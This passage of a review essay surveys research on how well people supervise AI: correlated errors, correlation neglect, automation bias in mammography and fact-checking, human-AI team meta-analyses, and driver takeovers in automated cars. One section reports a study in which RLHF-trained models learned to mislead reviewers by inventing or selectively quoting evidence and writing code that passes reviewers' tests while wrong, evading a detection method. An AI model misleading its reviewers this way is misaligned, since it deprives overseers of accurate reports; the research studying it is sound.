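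That correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Studies of error consistency have found the same ordering. A mixed pair often did better than two people or two networks, sometimes even when one member was clearly worse than the other, but only if the difference in accuracy was fairly small. In a two-choice task with a correlation of 0.4, an AI that was right 97.7% of the time would gain nothing from a supervisor who was right 79% of the time.

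The experiment also shows that accuracy depends on how the model combines a pair's judgments, even when the errors stay the same. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their answers, and 74.8% when it also used both members' confidence and allowed for the categories that each tended to confuse. The networks' confidence helped more than people's, probably because each network scored all 16 categories while people rated only the answer they chose.

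Later work supports this for a different kind of task, again with small gaps in ability. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models to tell real research abstracts from versions with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts. Adding a human to any team of models still improved it, but not reliably when the method for combining their judgments ignored confidence. Yáñez and colleagues chose not to use the best models available, because a far better teammate might leave the human with nothing to add. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would help a current model at the same task.

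In both studies, a computer combined the judgements, using weights for each member that a statistical method had learned from cases with known answers. A supervisor of a deployed system rarely has such weights. Even when a computer combines the judgements, the gain can be small. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of tasks related to AI safety. Human and AI errors differed enough to leave considerable room for improvement, but the combination methods they tried did little better, on average, than the better of the two alone.

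### Counting the same evidence twice

An ideal team allows for the evidence its members share, but people often treat judgements based on the same evidence as if they were independent, which economists call correlation neglect. Suppose a driver mistakes the trailer's pale roof for a road sign because of its colour, and the camera system, relying on the same colour, also outputs "road sign". The system's answer adds almost no new evidence, so a driver who treats it as separate confirmation will be much too sure and will need more contrary evidence before braking.

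Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who estimates a quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, with help from an AI. Both draw on a common pool of clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision, τ, is one divided by the variance of an estimate, so a higher τ means a better one. If the person combines the two estimates as though they were independent, the average squared error is

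error = 1/T + 2λ·τ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ_A and τ_H are the precisions of the AI and the person, and τ_0 is the precision of the person's assumption before seeing any evidence. The first term is the error the person would have if the two sources were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The table sets τ_0 and τ_H to 1 and assumes the person already has two-thirds of the AI's clues.

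| AI's precision | Error, person alone | Error, person with AI | Error, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.769 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.435 |

The weak AI makes the person slightly worse, because the little it adds does not make up for the double-counting. An AI as good as the person helps, and a somewhat better one would do best if left alone. Amin and colleagues prove that an AI can cause this harm only when the overlap is more than one half. Below that, an AI of any strength helps even someone who ignores the overlap completely. With these numbers, when the overlap is above three-quarters, the person and AI together never do better than the better of the two alone. The harm comes from how people use the AI's estimate, since someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would never be worse off for having it.

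A follow-up, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), tested a version of the model for yes-or-no decisions and found that people mostly made a different mistake, giving the AI's evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. The data came from an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Those paired with GPT-4o reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone was right 88% of the time.

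The data rule out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely, but cannot show how well they allowed for it. Their accuracy in doing so hardly mattered here because the overlap was small, at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b, the weaker AI. Distrust also protects against double-counting, since someone who discounts the AI also discounts the evidence it repeats. For people as distrustful as these workers, the model predicts harm only if the overlap exceeds about 86%.

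Trusting the AI more would have helped some workers more than others. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled disagreements using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on each question. The rule did 2.6 percentage points better than the workers with GPT-4o but 1.4 points worse with Llama. This is probably because workers, unlike the rule, could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which helped more when the AI was often wrong. A supervisor cannot judge reasoning this way when a camera system outputs only a label.

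Errors may well overlap more when a supervisor and a machine look at the same image than when they answer exam questions from memory. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss. Prompting an existing model to differ from people seems a poor substitute. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. Asking the models to argue against people's reasoning, correct people's likely mistakes or rely on different information did not reliably change that.

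### The case for human-like errors

One advantage of a machine that fails where people fail is that its errors should be easier to anticipate. A driver knows that fog and low sun make it hard to see, and can slow down or take over before the camera system gets anything wrong. The driver has no similar warning that a system may label an armchair as road. Anticipating errors is most useful when the supervisor can respond well without knowing the right answer, as when a driver slows down in fog despite seeing no better than the camera.

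People also seem to prefer advisers that make familiar mistakes. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) first had 305 people estimate whether faces belonged to someone over 21, whether defendants would reoffend and whether speed-daters wanted to meet again. They then built equally accurate artificial advisers that made different errors. One kind was wrong only on the cases people found hardest, another only on those they found easiest, and a third at random. Another 596 people each answered 50 questions with one of these advisers. After each of the first 25, they learned whether they and the adviser had been right.

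People rated the human-like advisers as more predictable, more useful and more accurate, though they were no more accurate. When an adviser disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 43% of the time if its errors were human-like and 26% of the time if they were the opposite. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also give estimates that separate good advice from bad:

| Adviser's errors | People accepted correct opposing advice | People accepted wrong opposing advice |
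|---|---|---|
| Where people also err | 47% | 34% |
| Where people are usually right | 36% | 12% |

With the human-like adviser, people made fewer false overrides (rejections of correct advice) per disagreement, but they also let through many more of its errors. People's d′ for detecting the adviser's errors was about 0.3 with the human-like adviser and 0.8 with its opposite. Their greater willingness to accept the human-like adviser's advice was therefore mostly a shift in criterion. They were worse at telling when it was wrong, as one would expect, since its errors were on questions that people found hard.

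The dissimilar advisers improved people's final accuracy slightly more, but the difference was barely statistically significant. They also fell further short of their oracle ceiling, because people ignored so much of their good advice. Both kinds of adviser were extreme cases, built so that their errors matched or avoided people's almost perfectly, and the participants were not professionals. The experiment also measured whether people felt able to predict the adviser but did not test their predictions.

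Similar errors also reduce false overrides in a way that doesn't depend on trust. In the road example, if the supervisor's answer always stands, each extra shared error means one fewer false override but also one fewer correction. This helps only if a false override does more harm than an uncorrected machine error. That could be true where an unnecessary emergency stop on a busy road is more dangerous than hitting a plastic bag, but not where the object may be a trailer. If the vehicle instead stops at every disagreement, each extra shared error prevents two stops and adds one undetected error. More overlap then helps only if an undetected error does less harm than two stops.

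The benefit of predictability depends on the supervisor knowing which cases are hard. People can tell that fog makes a case difficult, but they can also be confidently wrong, and training may concentrate a machine's errors in the cases where they are. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which discusses using AI agents to do safety research, argues that an agent trained on flawed human judgements will learn the flaws. Its remaining errors will tend to resemble those people miss, so later human review is unlikely to catch them. A reviewer would have no more warning of such an error than of the armchair, and would be more likely to agree with it.

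## What happens when people check an AI's answers?

The calculations so far treated a supervisor's errors as fixed. But supervisors often see the AI's answer before they decide, and this can change which errors they make. Someone who would have recognised the overturned trailer unaided might accept "road sign" after seeing the AI's label. In experiments, people usually do better with an AI's help than without it. But when the AI is more accurate than they are, people using its help tend to do worse than the AI alone, and the help can make them catch fewer of its errors.

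### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

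| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, when choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, when creating content | +0.19 |

The average loss of 0.23 is small but statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The gain for creating content is not statistically significant. Checking an answer usually means choosing between fixed options, and the losses occurred in tasks of that kind.

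One of the pooled studies used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. If the errors had been unrelated, the oracle ceiling (the accuracy from choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it) would have been about 95% for birds and 88% for reviews, so people with the AI could have beaten the better of the two on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's answer. A simpler reason may also be that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and mostly keeping one's own answers reduces accuracy much more when the AI is the better judge.

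The gap remains with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for and analysed experiments in which people used generative AI. They found 420 suitable papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some studies, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the result closely matches the earlier one.

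Neither analysis means that an organisation should always remove the person. The better of the person or the AI working alone is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know which is better for the cases it handles. Average performance also doesn't show whether people caught the AI's errors, which is a supervisor's job.

### Fewer of the AI's errors caught

Shi and colleagues, whose attempts to combine human and AI judgements improved results little on average, also scored people separately on the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. Their eight sets of tasks contained 3,957 questions. In some sets, people decided whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it. In others, they judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which statements about a culture were true. At least three online workers answered each question in each condition,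 and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

Without assistance, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%.

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | Both right: 49.8% | Only Sonnet right: 15.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | Only people right: 12.7% | Both wrong: 22.0% |

People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions. The oracle ceiling, the accuracy from choosing the right answer whenever either had it, was therefore 78.0%, nearly 13 percentage points above Sonnet alone. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only 13% of the questions. People were right on about 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, far below their overall accuracy.

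People still helped more than a second model would have. On the questions set aside for testing, people's errors correlated with a model's at φ = 0.41, while Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Flash's errors correlated at 0.60. People were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets. This matches the pattern in image recognition.

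Part of the difference between people and Sonnet lay in how readily each raised an alarm. On robot instructions that specified the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. However, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, and people correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. People therefore seem to have had a lower threshold for calling a task dangerous, but Sonnet raised the alarm more readily on messages about insider trading. It caught four deceptive messages that people missed, but wrongly flagged 31 honest ones that people judged correctly. A developer could perhaps get some of the benefit of adding a person by adjusting the model's threshold for each task instead.

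Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, to discourage people from just accepting its top answer. In the other, Gemini split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table shows how often people were right. The figures for questions that the AI got right are calculated from the other results, so they are approximate.

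| Assistance | Questions | People alone | People with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| | Sonnet right | 76% | 84% |
| | Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| | Gemini right | 78% | 89% |
| | Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people became more accurate overall but caught about 40% fewer of its errors. An organisation that measured only its reviewers' accuracy would think the assistance was working. But if it already had the AI's answers and wanted reviewers to correct them, the assistance would have made the reviewers less useful. With Sonnet's candidates, the oracle ceiling fell from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

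People also showed little skill in deciding when to follow Sonnet. If they had copied its answers on a random 44% of the questions and kept their original answers on the rest, they would have caught the same share of its errors. They would also have been right on about 87% of the questions it got right, slightly more than the 84% they achieved. This comparison is a little unfair, because on two sets of tasks researchers scored a version of Sonnet that could search the web, while the version that assisted people could not. With Gemini's help, people did slightly better than they would have by copying at random.

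The recorded answers suggest how this happened. In one question, a simulated trading agent bought shares after insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The reference answer was that the report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted people agreed. Sonnet's candidates included that answer, but all three people who saw them chose "deceptive", with less confidence on average than the unassisted group. More generally, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. Hiding the ranking did not prevent this, possibly because the written reasons for Sonnet's preferred answer were more persuasive.

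Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the questions about cultures it answered 96% of the smaller questions itself, so people spent most of their time reviewing its work. Splitting up a question could also create new errors. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fitted two clues. Gemini's final answer was right, but people saw only its smaller questions, and the three people each named a different wrong director.

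The effect also appeared on unsafe robot plans, where a missed error could be dangerous. People's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and to 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions.

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies rather than as one randomised experiment, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Still, a weaker assisted group would not explain why people with assistance did better whenever the AI was right, and the same pattern appeared with two methods and two models. It is less clear how far the results generalise, because the workers were not specialists and neither model is among the strongest now available. The researchers also kept only sets of tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the AI's error rates are much higher than they would be on easier work. Specialists checking a more reliable model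 might catch a larger or smaller share of its errors.

### When the machine marks nothing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it failed to flag. Complacency, a gradual loss of attention to a machine that usually works, matters more when people monitor one continuously. Breast screening provides some of the most detailed evidence of what people miss when a machine flags nothing.

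In a British trial, 50 professional mammogram readers examined 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer. They saw each case once with a computer's marks on suspicious areas and once without. On average, the marks did not significantly change the share of cancers they found or their false alarms. The trial included few cancers that the computer had missed, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). Thirty had cancer, and the computer had failed to mark the cancer in 20 of those. Twenty readers examined the cases with the marks, and 19 others examined them without.

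| Case | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only other areas marked | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, something marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, nothing marked | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding those six, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers when they used the computer and 54% when they didn't.

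Signal detection theory helps to separate two possible causes. In cases where the computer marked nothing, readers who used it seem to have wanted considerably more evidence before recalling a patient. The table's percentages give a criterion of about 1.18 with the computer and 0.64 without it. Readers who used the computer may also have been somewhat worse at telling which patients had cancer, since sensitivity (d′) was about 0.75 with it and 1.07 without it.

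It can be reasonable for a reader to want more evidence before recalling a patient. The computer placed an average of about two marks on each case, most of them false, so a mammogram with no marks stood out as probably healthy. Under the rule for β*, a reader should be more reluctant to recall such a patient if the computer rarely misses cancers. But here it had missed two-thirds of the cancers, and the readers did not know that. A supervisor can face the same problem with novel input, because the machine may have become much less reliable without any visible sign.

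Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers at random, because they decided to add the group without marks only after seeing the first group's results. The group without marks also found more of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly, though not significantly more, so its readers may have been more willing to recall patients. The original trial allows a better comparison, since the same readers saw every case with and without the computer's help. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) looked at the cancers on which a reader's two decisions differed. When the computer had marked the cancer, the decision made with its help was correct 147 times and wrong 113 times. When it had missed the cancer, that decision was correct 73 times and wrong 89 times. Wrong output therefore seemed to mislead readers, but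 the effect was much smaller than in the later experiment.

Readers in the trial also did not get the full benefit of the computer's marks. Without the computer, they missed 24.7% of cancers. If they had acted on every correct mark and never been misled, they would have missed only 14.3%. They fell short of this partly because they dismissed correct marks along with the many false ones. The computer also tended to miss the cancers that readers found difficult, which limited how much it could help.

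The researchers also watched readers at work. Some readers took the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a patient, although the computer's makers had designed the computer only to draw attention to suspicious areas. Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence that readers searched unmarked images less carefully, though they could not rule it out. If readers did search these images as carefully, they mostly made these misses by dismissing something they had seen, and making them look for longer might not help much.

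Skilled readers could also do worse with the computer's help. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial and ranked readers by their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate without the computer. With its help, the 44 lower-ranked readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six highest-ranked readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder ones. The computer had correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the harder ones, so it was less reliable on the cancers where the best readers had most to contribute.

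The size of that loss is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points. The researchers also chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the results. People selected for an unusually good performance tend to do less well the next time, because some of it was luck. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this had much influence, but with six readers it is hard to be sure. All these experiments used a screening tool from around the turn of the century, so they are better evidence of how readers can go wrong than of how often they do so with current software.

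### Evidence without a verdict

A missing mark seems to have made readers more reluctant to report a cancer, but a recommendation can make people more willing to say that something is there. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. They randomly assigned people to work alone or with one of four kinds of help from a simulated AI, which was right 70% of the time.

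People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower if the recommendation came with an explanation. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. People who could explore the evidence but received no recommendation had much the same criterion as those working alone. They took 48.5 seconds per question, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the subject had a higher d′ but not a different criterion, which suggests that knowledge may not protect people from this shift. The participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so the results are weak evidence about professionals.

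Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a similar idea on a more realistic job, checking 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual errors. Their AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority answer among several people.

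People were therefore much worse than the AI overall, but they did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human majority's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct answers than the AI gave alone.

The researchers then showed people different parts of the AI's work. Seeing its verdict, confidence and explanation made people rely on it too much. Seeing only the search results and selected quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. With this help, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that reviewers might always defer to an AI that has "spoon-fed" them a persuasive explanation.

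This is a better result than those of Shi and colleagues, but it comes from one task, which is particularly well suited to evidence without a verdict. A quotation from a reliable source can settle whether a sentence is true, but a camera system has no obvious equivalent to show a driver, apart from the image itself. The search results and quotations also stopped helping as people got better at checking sentences with practice, and the forms of help that steered them towards an answer became harmful.

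People in this arrangement also never saw most of the AI's mistakes. The reported accuracies imply that it got about 236 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that people reviewed. The AI was confident in its wrong answers on the other 125 or so. Confidence can be an even worse guide on other tasks. Shi and colleagues found 39 unsafe robot tasks on which people were right and Sonnet gave the same wrong answer on all five attempts. A rule that chose the more confident answer, with ties going to the AI, discarded all 39 of the correct human answers.

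### Errors that survive human approval

People's judgements can also affect which errors an AI makes, because training on them tends to leave the errors that people miss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the original model to produce answers that the second model rates highly.

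Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Sixty of the errors are obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other 40 are subtle, and reviewers catch 10% of them. If training removes each type of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the numbers change as follows.

| Type of error | Errors before training | Caught by reviewers | Errors after training | Caught by reviewers |
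|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 60 | 54 | 6 | About 5 |
| Subtle | 40 | 4 | 36 | About 4 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 42 | 9 |

Training has more than halved the number of errors, but reviewers now catch 21% of them, down from 58%. Undetected errors still fall, from 42 to 33, but a manager who still assumed the old catch rate would greatly overestimate how many errors the reviewers catch.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training can also make wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The participants could test the programs, and they earned more for correct judgements.

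The models barely became more accurate, but people approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On reading questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training, and from 47% to 70% with another. On programs that a model got wrong both times, the share rose by 18 points. After training, the models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read.

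The programming result shows how a model can adapt to its reviewers' habits. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for human approval. The model learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' tests but were partly wrong. It also made fewer of the common mistakes that people usually look for.

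The researchers tried to detect the misleading answers from the models' internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these answers.

Both models had about seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the reviewers had limited time. The experiment shows that ordinary training can have this effect, but not how strong the effect is in current models, whose developers also use many other kinds of feedback. Later results from Shi and colleagues suggest that the conditions for it remain. People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions when people worked alone, and on about 28% when people saw Sonnet's candidate answers. Where both gave the same wrong answer, training on those judgements would reward the error. Shi and colleagues give a similar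 warning about using assisted reviewers to train more capable systems. Their data cannot show whether earlier training on human approval caused any of the overlap, since some questions may simply be hard for both people and models.

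## Can a supervisor on standby take over when the machine fails?

The reviewers in those experiments knew which answer to judge and usually had minutes to do it. A driver supervising a partly automated car may have only seconds, and often gets no warning. Researchers call a failure that triggers no warning a silent failure. The overturned trailer could easily cause one, because a system that labels it "road sign" has detected nothing to warn about.

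A driver who would recognise the trailer in a photograph may still hit it. The driver's attention may have drifted, or they may see the trailer and expect the car to brake. Even a driver who is paying attention and doesn't expect the car to brake needs time to work out what is happening and then to steer or brake.

### Attention that drifts

People tend to get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call vigilance decline. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which people pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, they did about as well with automation as when driving manually, but their performance declined more over the drive with automation. They became worse at telling hazards from harmless events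 (a loss of sensitivity, or d′) and raised more false alarms. By contrast, people searching for rare targets mostly miss them because they need more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion).

People can quickly become complacent about a machine that usually works, as Victor, Tivesten and colleagues found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). In the first of their three experiments, 30 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The researchers asked them to watch how it drove and banned phones, but gave no reminders. Every participant looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight, with a maximum of 39.6 seconds. One person was asleep when an obstacle appeared, though the car braked for it automatically.

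Drivers may not realise how far their attention has slipped. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a Macquarie University simulator study in which people using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness, and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes a user of partial automation who describes forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or on a phone call, until the car beeped and required them to take over.

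Telling people to do nothing but watch may not prevent slow takeovers. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that long passive observation can slow a takeover, and that a moderate amount of other activity can bring takeover time back to normal. But drivers holding a phone or tablet are much slower to take over.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

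Victor and colleagues' other two experiments tested whether drivers who kept watching would also intervene. The 76 participants worked for Volvo, but not on developing automated driving. Each supervised an automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The cars then approached an obstacle, either a filled garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see it about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it until swerving away about three seconds before impact. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning.

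Sixteen of the drivers had read a manual that told them to supervise the car and intervene when necessary. The other 60 had half an hour of training, including videos, which told them the car would not detect objects in the road. All 76 got reminders if they looked away too much, and half of the trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Preparation | Hands on wheel required? | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
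|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | No | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | No | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Car | 5 of 15 |

In total, 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The reminders kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Of the nine people who crashed despite being required to keep their hands on the wheel, seven were holding it.

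Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers expecting more of the car than it could do. The drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for drivers who didn't crash. The car's half hour of faultless driving seems to have outweighed explicit training for many of those who crashed.

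Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video to time the reactions of the same 76 drivers. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust in the car, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Both groups typically showed the first sign of noticing something unexpected about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but the low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before it and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds before. About half of those who crashed never steered at all. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake wait until the obstacle looks larger before acting.

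The drivers rated their trust after the event, so some who had crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they did nothing. They also knew they were in an experiment, and some said hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous. The 28% is therefore not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on real roads.

"Eyes on the road" also describes only the last few seconds. Another analysis, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road earlier in the drive. Complacency may have contributed to the crashes, even though these drivers were looking at the obstacle by the end.

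### From hazard to control

Most research on takeovers measures the time from a warning to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected 520 average times from 129 studies, almost all of them done in simulators. These averages had a mean of 2.7 seconds and ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have more time generally take more, so these figures do not show how fast people could respond if they had to.

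Comparisons within studies are more informative. Holding a device added 1.3 seconds to drivers' response time on average, and closed eyes added 1.2, though few studies tested closed eyes. Drivers responded 0.6 seconds faster with a warning than without one, and one second faster the second time they had to take over.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) note that takeover times usually have a long tail, meaning some drivers take much longer than average. A car that allows only enough time for the average driver will therefore leave some without enough. They also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They warn that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

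Drivers can take longer to respond to silent failures. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) studied one in which the car drifted out of its lane. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off after 8.5. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the lane boundary. This does not necessarily conflict with the test-track result, because a driver holding the wheel may feel a steering error but cannot feel an obstacle ahead.

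The table puts these measurements in order. They come from different experiments and some overlap, so they cannot simply be added together.

| Stage | Measured or calculated time |
|---|---|
| Driver looks at the hazard | Pedestrian approaching from the left: 1.9 s by day, 2.3 s after dark (Lee and colleagues) |
| Driver realises that the car will not deal with it | About 6 s from first visible reaction to steering, though the car in front hid the obstacle for most of this (Pipkorn and colleagues) |
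| Driver first steers or brakes | After a warning: 2.7 s on average (Zhang and colleagues). After a silent drift: 3.7 s hands-on, 8.5 s hands-off (Hussain and colleagues) |
| Car slows or changes course enough | 2.4 s to stop from 70 km/h, or 3.8 s from 110 km/h, if braking at 8 m/s² |

At 110 km/h, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to brake travels 83 metres before braking and another 58 while stopping, a total of about 141 metres. A driver who takes 8.5 seconds needs about 318 metres. If the trailer comes into view 150 metres ahead, the first driver stops just short of it and the second hits it before braking.

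A driver can also make a quick first response without understanding the scene. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a commentary on supervised driving, argues that someone who has mentally tuned out can easily take tens of seconds to regain awareness. This is a rough estimate, not a measurement, but it suggests that a driver may have to choose between braking and swerving long before knowing what is in the next lane.

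Warnings help only if they come early enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests in which two real vehicles asked the driver to take over about half a second before they left the lane. For most drivers, a warning that late is little better than no warning.

### Recent tests without a warning

Lee and colleagues tested 48 drivers at the University of Leeds, both as they drove manually and as they supervised an automated car with their hands off the wheel. They told the drivers that the automation could not detect any hazards. When a pedestrian crossed or an oncoming car turned across their path, drivers looked at the hazard about equally early in both conditions. But when supervising, they began to brake or steer 0.6 to 1.0 seconds later, and they were less likely to respond to a pedestrian who approached the road but then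 stopped. Supervising therefore seems to have made these drivers less cautious.

In *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), 48 drivers in a simulator each faced six failures that came with no warning, after one practice failure. The hazards included roadworks and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Drivers could see each hazard, or a clue to it, at least eight seconds ahead. They did not take over in about 15% of the recorded events, and when they did, they had 1.1 seconds left on average. At 50 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in that time and needs about 12 to stop under hard braking. The simulator paused when a driver took over, so some takeovers counted as successes might still have ended in a crash. Three-quarters of the drivers also had displays that most supervisors lack, showing what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both.

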